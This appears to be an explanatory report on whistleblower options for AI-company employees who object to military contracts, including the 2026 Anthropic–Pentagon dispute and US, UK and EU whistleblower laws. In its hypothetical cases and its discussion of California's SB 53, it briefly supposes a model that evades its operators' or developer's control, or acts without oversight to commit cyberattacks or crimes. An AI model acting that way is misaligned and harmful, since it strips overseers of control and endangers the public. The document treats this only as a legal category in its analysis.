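# How Employees of AI Companies Raise Concerns About Company Contracts

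## What a concern about a contract is, and why it is hard to raise

AI companies sell access to their models to businesses, public agencies and armed forces, and some of their employees object to particular sales. An employee may think the company should not deal with a certain customer at all, or may accept the customer but object to the terms, for example because nothing in the contract stops a government from using the model to watch its own citizens. In 2026 such objections became public at Google and OpenAI, after the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025) pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms. These let a government customer use a model for any legal purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, while OpenAI and Google signed.

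### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied much of the vocabulary for such disputes. When an organisation people belong to or buy from gets worse, they can leave, which the economist called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For an employee, voice means trying to change a company's decision from within, by argument or pressure. Exit means leaving, quietly or with a public explanation. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. The threat of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers have reason to listen to someone they would hate to lose, but an actual departure leaves the company with one fewer critic.

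Most researchers use a definition of whistleblowing that the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli published in 1985. Under it, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate" practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. The recipient can be inside the organisation, like a compliance officer, or outside it, like a regulator. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm for speaking up) because of its content, its recipient and the person making it. Near and Miceli's definition is much wider than most statutes, so an employee can be a whistleblower under it and have no legal protection.

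To leak is to pass non-public company information to a journalist or the public without permission. A leak can be whistleblowing or gossip. An open letter is a signed statement of demands that its authors publish, while a petition may stay inside the company. Signing either is normally an act of voice and need not reveal any secret.

### Why a lawful contract fits whistleblowing badly

An employee who thinks the company should not have sold to the Pentagon on the agreed terms usually has no violation to report, because the company has broken no rule and its executives have the authority to sign contracts. By contrast, an engineer who finds that the company billed the government for work nobody did can report a broken law to an agency that enforces it, with the invoices as proof. A tester who learns that the company shipped a model after it failed a required safety check can likewise point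 to the standard and the failed result.

Some employees raise concerns about a contract without alleging a mistake. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written a few days after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, an OpenAI employee said they would prefer the company to work on science, healthcare, education or even commercial products before anything related to weapons or spying. If somebody had to do that work, they would rather another company did it. A compliance officer could not investigate this preference, and only the people who set the company's direction can answer it.

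Other objectors do allege harm, and showing that a contract is lawful does little to answer them. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that US authorities may buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems. In practice this amounts to mass surveillance of Americans, even though several statutes and the Fourth Amendment would seem to forbid it. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's AI laboratory DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, had made a similar point to colleagues in February. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalled telling them that the word "lawful" was comforting at first, but that Congress did not write the surveillance laws with AI in mind and that lawful uses could also include autonomous weapons. These objectors are complaining that the law has fallen behind the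 technology, and an internal channel that exists to catch breaches of law has no standard for assessing that complaint.

Near and Miceli's word "immoral" seems to allow for such a complaint. But their definition also requires that the employer control the practice, and a company that hands over a model gives up much of that control. Even Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were "a purely contractual limit", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Google employees raised the same difficulty about classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explained that Google cannot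 see the queries, the outputs or the resulting decisions. An employee who objects before any misuse is therefore reporting something a third party might do later, out of the company's sight.

It is also unclear who could act on an employee's report. The government is the customer, and most of the bodies that would ordinarily hear a complaint about a defence supplier are part of it. Congress could legislate limits, but it had made little progress by late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

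Employees may also not know what a contract says, or even that it exists. Google did not tell its staff when it signed its Pentagon deal, and they found out from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine internal newsletter from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, which expressed support for a consensus on "lawful use of AI" but did not mention a coming deal. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had urged employees to trust them. The full details of the contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so managers can answer an objection to almost any clause by saying that the employee has not read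 the contract, and the employee has no legitimate way to check.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The events up to early March 2026 come mainly from the district court's account of the undisputed facts.

- **July 2025.** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.
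- **Autumn 2025.** The Pentagon tells Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gives up most of them and keeps those two as red lines, meaning uses that a company or its staff say they will not support.
- **9 January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructs officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it does not, the Pentagon will designate it a supply chain risk, or may instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
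- **26 February.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses.
- **27 February.** President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation. Within hours OpenAI secures a Pentagon deal of its own, as Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported.
- **4 March.** Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation. On 9 March it sues in two courts.
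- **Late April.** Google signs a deal for classified work, and the news outlet The Information reports its terms.

The statute that the district court examined defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies, according to Nolan.

These dates gave employees little opportunity to raise concerns. Anthropic had three days between the ultimatum and the deadline, and OpenAI's staff had a few hours between the collapse of Anthropic's talks and their own company's deal. Google's staff had about two months, but no draft to comment on. Employees who wait to learn the terms before objecting will probably be objecting to a signed contract, while those who object earlier have to rely on press reports and guesswork.

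Managers could also answer that the Pentagon had other suppliers. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By May, Nolan listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that had accepted similar terms. An employee who wants the company to refuse must therefore explain what a refusal would achieve if a competitor takes the work. The employee could reply that the industry was still setting its precedents. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and that the worry was how hard it would be to tighten such contracts once more capable systems arrive.

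### What the contracts require

Google's contract contains a sentence about surveillance and weapons that looks like a restriction. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued in comments that Transformer quoted that it is not one, because "should not" has a different legal effect from "shall not" or "will not". The main reported terms are these:

| Reported term | Practical effect |
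| --- | --- |
| The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful governmental purpose" | The Pentagon must keep within the law, as it must anyway |
| The system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, unless people suitably oversee and control it | A statement of intention, which in Bullock's reading the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow |
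| Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | Google cannot block a lawful use it dislikes |
| Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request | A duty on Google, with no matching duty on the Pentagon |

On this reading, the Pentagon has promised only to obey the law. The last term matters most to people who build safeguards, since Google might have to remove a filter that was working as they designed it. Reuters could not verify The Information's report, according to the version of its story in The Jerusalem Post, and a classified contract may contain undisclosed clauses. But Google's public defence does not contradict the reported wording. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus"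 against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson called providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms a responsible way to support national security.

OpenAI announced three red lines for its own deal: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, Axios reported. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacks. But OpenAI had published only part of the text, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI obtained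 firmer terms than Google, but does not show how firm they are.

### Where Anthropic's court case stands

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal was reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore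 continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

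The outcome also matters to employees of other companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so an executive who prefers to sign can cite that loss as a reason not to refuse. In seeking a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court reverses the ruling, colleagues who argue for red lines will find it easier to make their case.

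### The employee's choices in order

An employee with a concern about a contract does best to first identify what kind of concern it is. "We should not sell to this customer" is a disagreement with a lawful decision, while "The company told the public that the contract contains a limit, and it does not" is an allegation of a false statement, which the law may treat quite differently. The distinction affects the employee's next step, which is to consider how speaking up could harm them and whether any legal protection applies.

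The employee can then raise the concern inside the company with a manager, an ethics or compliance office, or the executives who will decide. If those channels fail, or there is no time for them, the employee can act with colleagues through a petition, an open letter or a union. Reporting the concern outside the company to a regulator, an inspector or a legislator works best when it falls within their powers. The remaining options are to leak information or leave the company.

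People do not always follow this order. Turner wrote to executives, gathered signatures for an internal petition and drafted 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight proposals, and left only after Google had signed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned within two weeks of the company's deal. The order still makes practical sense, because an employee can try everything else after a private conversation but may never get that conversation after a leak.

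## Which concerns the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an employer may dismiss someone for speaking up unless a statute for that industry or subject, a state law or a court doctrine forbids it. Each of these laws has its own limits, so an employee who reports a real crime to the wrong person can have no legal claim.

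Consider an engineer in California whose employer develops large AI models and has agreed to supply one to the Pentagon. The engineer's concern could take four forms:

- **The lawful contract.** The Pentagon may use the model for any lawful purpose. The company has deceived nobody, but the engineer thinks the sale is wrong.
- **The misled investors.** Executives told investors that the contract forbids domestic surveillance, and it does not.
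- **The false test results.** The company won the contract with reliability figures that it had made up.
- **The catastrophic risk.** The engineer's tests suggest that the model could escape its operators' control and cause mass deaths.

### California's general rule

Most companies that develop the largest models are headquartered in California, so their employees are most likely to need section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects employees who report information that they have "reasonable cause to believe" discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees who turn out to be mistaken are still protected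 if their belief was reasonable.

The California section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters to people who test models for a living. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published with the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), points out that in some states an employer can argue that a safety researcher who raised a danger was merely doing their work. The section also does not require the violation to be the employer's own, so an engineer who learned that a government customer was using the model for illegal surveillance could probably rely on it too.

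An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and lawyers' fees. The employer also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to the Shouse Law Group, a law firm. Ganz and Koch note that in California this money goes to the employee. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, state law presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise.

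These protections cover only concerns about violations of the law. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company legally releases the model anyway, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who tells the government. It also does not protect an engineer who objects to a lawful contract, and the engineer has no test result to support the objection.

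Judges have filled some of the gaps between statutes. In many states, an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and this rule sometimes covers employees who report a public danger. But the result depends heavily on how a particular court reads the facts, and in LawAI's view even a lawyer often cannot predict it. This makes the protection unreliable for an employee deciding whether to speak.

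### Catastrophic risk, and the exception for the federal government

California closed part of the gap with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law lets some employees report a danger without identifying a broken law. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

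These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deaths from a loss of control over a model. A safety tester would normally qualify, but a salesperson who negotiated the Pentagon contract would not. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Section 1102.5 still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

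The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
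- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI criticised an earlier draft for this structure. It gave the example of a model that coaches terrorists to use conventional explosives, which fits none of the listed routes. The legislature later lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 but kept the list, so the example still falls outside the law.

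The definition leaves out any risk from "Lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon may lawfully field an autonomous weapon, a safety tester cannot use SB 53 to report the danger that it will kill a crowd by mistake, even though that harm seems to fit the second item. The exception excludes most of the military uses that employees objected to in 2026, since the contracts in question allowed only lawful uses. It does not exclude unlawful federal conduct or anything a foreign government does.

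The engineer with evidence of catastrophic risk is less clearly protected. If the model escaped its operators during a lawful military deployment, the company could argue that the risk came from the government's activity, while the engineer could argue that it came from a defect the company had trained into the model. The text of the law does not settle which argument is right. The engineer's case is stronger if the same defect would be dangerous in the commercial version, because the risk would not depend on what the Pentagon does.

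Under a second provision, a developer's federal contract prevails where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with its terms. A secrecy clause in a classified contract might therefore override an employee's right to report to California's Attorney General. It would be less likely to conflict with the right to report to a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow risk employee with power to act.

The law is fairly strong for those it covers. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees, and the law's remedies are in addition to those under section 1102.5. Large developers must also provide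 an anonymous internal reporting process.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented reliability figures concealed a danger of losing control of the model, the engineer could report a violation of SB 53. A false assurance about domestic surveillance, however serious, would not violate it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include surveillance.

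Other states have begun to copy this model. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives risk staff similar protection and adds state recipients for their reports, according to a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect the same day, as quite similar to SB 53 and lists no separate whistleblower terms for it. Both states' general whistleblower laws may protect employees more. Illinois' general law protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety, LawAI notes. New York's rule is comparable, and neither requires 50 casualties or a particular route to harm. Ganz and Koch recommend the New York rule as a better standard for AI laws.

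### Staff of defence contractors

Federal law gives defence contractors' employees a separate protection, section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. It covers anyone who works for a Pentagon contractor, subcontractor or grantee, whatever their job and whichever state they live in. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract or grant, or a gross waste of Pentagon funds
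- an abuse of authority relating to a Pentagon contract
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract, including the competition for it and its negotiation
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The false test results clearly fall within this list, because the company broke the law in competing for the contract. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, would also help. It entitles employees who are punished for trying to stop such a fraud or bring a case about it to reinstatement and double back pay. A whistleblower whose case succeeds can also receive a share of the money the government recovers.

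A military use that the contract permits is normally not an "abuse of authority," even if the engineer finds it abhorrent. The statute defines the term as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or with successful performance of the contract. The engineer would do better to rely on the last item, which does not require anybody to have broken a law. Test data showing that the model misidentifies people in a system about to enter service would be evidence of a specific danger, but a general fear of where autonomous weapons may lead would not.

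The law protects employees only if they raise their concerns with members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, Pentagon staff who oversee contracts, law enforcement officials, courts, grand juries, or people inside the company whose job is to deal with misconduct. Journalists and ordinary colleagues are not on the list.

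An employee has three years after a reprisal to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates. The head of the agency then decides whether to order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost earnings, damages and costs. In a dispute over a military AI contract, the customer therefore makes the first decision about relief. If the agency head refuses relief or issues no order within 210 days, the employee can take the case to federal court, where either side can request a jury. A company may not punish an employee at a Pentagon official's request unless the request is a directive that leaves the company no discretion and that the official has the authority to issue.

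The largest gap in section 4701 is its exclusion of intelligence work. The section does not apply to agencies in the intelligence community, and it does not protect a disclosure by one of their contractors' employees if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to such an agency. The National Security Agency is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so the statute would not protect an engineer who learned through contract work that the agency was using the company's model on Americans' data. Domestic mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to support.

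Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (2019) covers intelligence agencies and their contractors, and protects lawful disclosures to a short list of recipients, such as the Director of National Intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) noted that the Director's policy specifically addresses contractors, but that opinions differ on whether the internal processes are transparent enough to prevent reprisals. The engineer would have to follow the rules for classified information throughout.

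### Misled investors

Two financial laws protect people who report that a company deceived its investors. One of them, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers companies that have securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, along with their consolidated subsidiaries and contractors, according to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so the act protects Google's employees. Staff of a privately held developer are also protected if the developer itself has registered securities or must file reports with the SEC.

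Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the concern can be about a breach of an SEC rule, a fraud on shareholders, or mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. Wire fraud could cover the false test results, because a company that emails invented figures to the Pentagon to win a contract may have committed it even if no investor saw them. The employee may report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone in the company who can investigate. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. But the employee has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor.

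The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 (15 U.S.C. § 78u-6) protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of the securities laws to the SEC, in the manner the SEC prescribes. The Act also covers employees of private companies, which can commit securities fraud when they sell shares. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can go straight to court, generally within six years, and win reinstatement and double back pay. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC also pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects.

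Legal protection can therefore depend on whom the employee tells. If the engineer tells only the company's compliance officer that executives misled investors, and the company fires the engineer the next day, Dodd-Frank offers no protection. Sarbanes-Oxley protects the engineer only if it covers the company. At a private developer, the engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects internal reports about any violation of federal law.

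The engineer also needs a statement that could have misled investors. Courts tend to treat general statements of good intention, such as a commitment to responsible AI, as too vague to do so. A statement like "The contract prohibits domestic surveillance" is specific enough to check against the contract. The statement must also matter to a person deciding whether to buy or hold the shares, which is easier to show if the company presented its restrictions as protection against a commercial or legal risk.

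### Britain and the European Union

Researchers at DeepMind's London headquarters can rely on Part IVA of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects employees and many agency staff and contractors. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, such as a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. The failure can take place in Britain or abroad.

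The last of these comes closer to covering concerns about a lawful military contract than most American laws do, because it doesn't require that a law be broken or that a minimum number of people be harmed. A researcher might argue that a planned targeting system is likely to endanger civilians in a foreign war. A tribunal would still want information that shows a likely danger, so an opinion about military work would not be enough. The argument therefore best suits someone who has seen how the system performs.

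The worker can report to the employer, a legal adviser or a regulator the government has designated for the subject. Stricter conditions apply to wider disclosures, including those to the press. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so a report about a classified contract could lose protection if it breaks official secrets law. If the employer dismisses the worker for a protected disclosure, a tribunal will treat the dismissal as unfair regardless of how long the worker was employed, and can award unlimited compensation.

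In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. It covers listed fields such as financial services, product safety and data protection, and the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules. A person may report inside the company or to a public authority, and may go public if those routes fail or the danger is imminent. If the person shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. National laws set the details of compensation. METR notes that employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce these protections. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

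This system largely excludes military contracts. The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves most defence procurement to national law. The engineer's colleague in Paris could report that the company broke the AI Act by failing to assess a risk posed by a general-purpose model on the European market, but could not use the Act to complain that an army had bought a version of that model.

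### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would replace some of this patchwork with a single federal standard for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025 as S.1792 with support from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The Act was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues analysed it and proposed amendments in a paper for AIWI, also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

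The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a company's models. Workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a responsible person inside the company. Those who faced retaliation could get their job back, along with double back pay with interest and further damages.

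For a contract dispute, the most important of AIWI's amendments would remove the words about a company's failure to respond appropriately. As the bill stands, an engineer would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and Gitau and colleagues expect companies to offer almost any response as a defence. Their objection is strong because an AI company criticised for a military contract can easily convene a review or add a paragraph to a policy, and a court would then have to decide whether that was appropriate with no earlier cases to guide it.

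AIWI would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws, to employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, and to people outside the company who have access to its systems under a written agreement. The last group includes independent evaluators, who do not work for the developer but may see that it has reported its test results selectively. Other amendments would increase the penalties for retaliation, with fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation and possible prison terms for the individuals responsible. The bill would also state that compensation includes equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An award limited to salary would therefore leave out about half the loss.

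AIWI's two publications, both co-written by Karl Koch, differ on whether the law should protect public disclosure, including to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch advise against this because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Illinois may soon set a precedent with SB 315. METR points out that one provision of the bill protects good-faith disclosure of a violation without naming a recipient, so it might cover disclosure to a journalist.

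One argument for narrower coverage is that it protects trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring an employee who knew them. A public report about a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends confidential terms of a lawful contract to a state official out of moral concern does not have that immunity.

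Protecting objections to lawful sales would also be difficult in practice. A judge can decide whether a company falsified a test or whether a danger was specific, but would have no legal standard for deciding whether the company should have sold to the Pentagon. The main whistleblower statute for federal employees similarly excludes most disagreement with lawful policy decisions. Bullock and Arnold partly answer this by arguing that the law lags behind new technology. They note that after the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, courts needed years to settle which such services were legal. Their argument supports protecting reports of danger before legislators have acted, but it gives less support to protecting moral objections. Even they expect that the bill would probably not protect fears about highly speculative future harms.

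### The four cases under each law

The table's entries apply if the engineer (or, for the European laws, a colleague in London or Paris) has reasonable grounds and reports to a recipient the law allows.

| Law | Lawful contract | Misled investors | False test results | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California section 1102.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone has broken a law or rule |
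| California SB 53, for risk staff | No | Only if the false statement concerned catastrophic risk | Only if the results concerned catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the risk comes from lawful federal activity |
| Section 4701, for defence contractors | Only with a substantial and specific danger | Arguable, if the fraud relates to the contract | Yes | Yes, outside intelligence work |
| False Claims Act | No | No | Yes | Only if the company concealed it to get paid |
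| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Yes, at a company it covers | Probably, as wire fraud | Only if the company also committed fraud |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Yes | Only if the company also misled investors | Only if the company also misled investors |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Only with a likely danger to someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive and AI Act | No | Only if it breaches EU financial rules | Doubtful for a defence sale | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act |
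| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Only with a specific danger that the company neglected | Yes, if the fraud is connected with AI | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

An engineer who dislikes a contract is more likely to be protected if they can point to a fact that suggests the company broke the law. The company's public statements are a good place to look for one. If the company told customers that the contract contains a limit, and the engineer knows that it does not, the statement may breach federal or state law against deceptive business practices, even if no investor relied on it. A message to the legal department that identifies the statement and explains why it is false would have a reasonable claim to protection under section 1102.5, unlike one that only calls the contract immoral. The engineer can raise both points in the same email, but stating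 the suspected violation clearly makes it harder for anyone to later describe the whole message as a complaint about policy.

Legal protection depends as much on who receives a concern as on what it says. An open letter about a lawful contract usually falls outside whistleblower law because of both its content and its audience. None of the federal statutes above lists the public as a recipient. If the signatories' demands concern their own working conditions, US labour law may protect them as a group where whistleblower law does not.

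## What an employee risks

An employee who objects to a lawful contract usually has no whistleblower protection, so the risk depends heavily on what they have signed. Employees normally sign an employment contract and an agreement about company shares, and those who handle classified work also sign a government secrecy agreement.

### What the employee has signed

| Duty | What it forbids | How long it usually lasts |
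| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Passing on non-public information, such as contract terms, test results or customers' plans | As long as the information stays secret, including after the employee leaves |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, often even if the criticism is true and uses only public facts | Whatever the contract states: the period of employment, a fixed term or life |
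| Equity conditions | Nothing directly, but shares or the right to sell them may depend on staying, signing exit papers or following company policy | Until the employee has sold the shares |
| Security clearance | Giving classified information to anyone without authorisation to receive it | For life, or until the government declassifies the information |

The difference between the first two duties, confidentiality and non-disparagement, matters in disputes over company contracts. An engineer who gives a reporter an unpublished term of a Pentagon contract breaches confidentiality. If the engineer instead reads the term in a newspaper and posts that the company was wrong to accept it, the post reveals nothing confidential but may still breach a non-disparagement clause. Most objections to lawful contracts are opinions about public facts, so a non-disparagement clause can stop employees from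 voicing them even when they disclose no secrets.

Equity conditions vary between companies, but employees typically earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares and normally keep the rest. Shares in a private company have no public market, so employees mostly sell them in tender offers, in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff. A company that can exclude someone from tender offers can make their vested shares almost useless to them for years.

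The strictest duties apply only to employees with a security clearance. In the United States, people with access to classified information sign a lifelong agreement with the government, and breaking it can be a crime. Employees who lose their clearance also lose any job that requires it, and courts rarely review the merits of the government's decision to revoke it. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors and has no public interest defence.

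### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or if they signed it and then broke it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the arrangement in Vox, wrote that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

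Under OpenAI's separation letter, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, the company's form of equity. The release contained the ban on criticism. Some people had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their units, the company pointed instead to its control over tender offers. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

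Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing trust in its leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement for departing employees, expecting this to cost him equity worth nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say that he had given up the money, and Kelsey Piper then reported on the agreements in Vox.

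On 18 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

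Documents that Vox published a few days later made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated April 2023, that contained a provision for taking back equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read it. Kwon's position was more awkward because he had signed a separation letter that stated the condition plainly, as the extract posted by the blogger Hasnain shows.

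OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo's stake. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

The letter did not mention tender offers, so former employees still had reason to be careful until they had sold their shares. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff take part in tender offers on equal terms. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before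 disclosing information to federal authorities.

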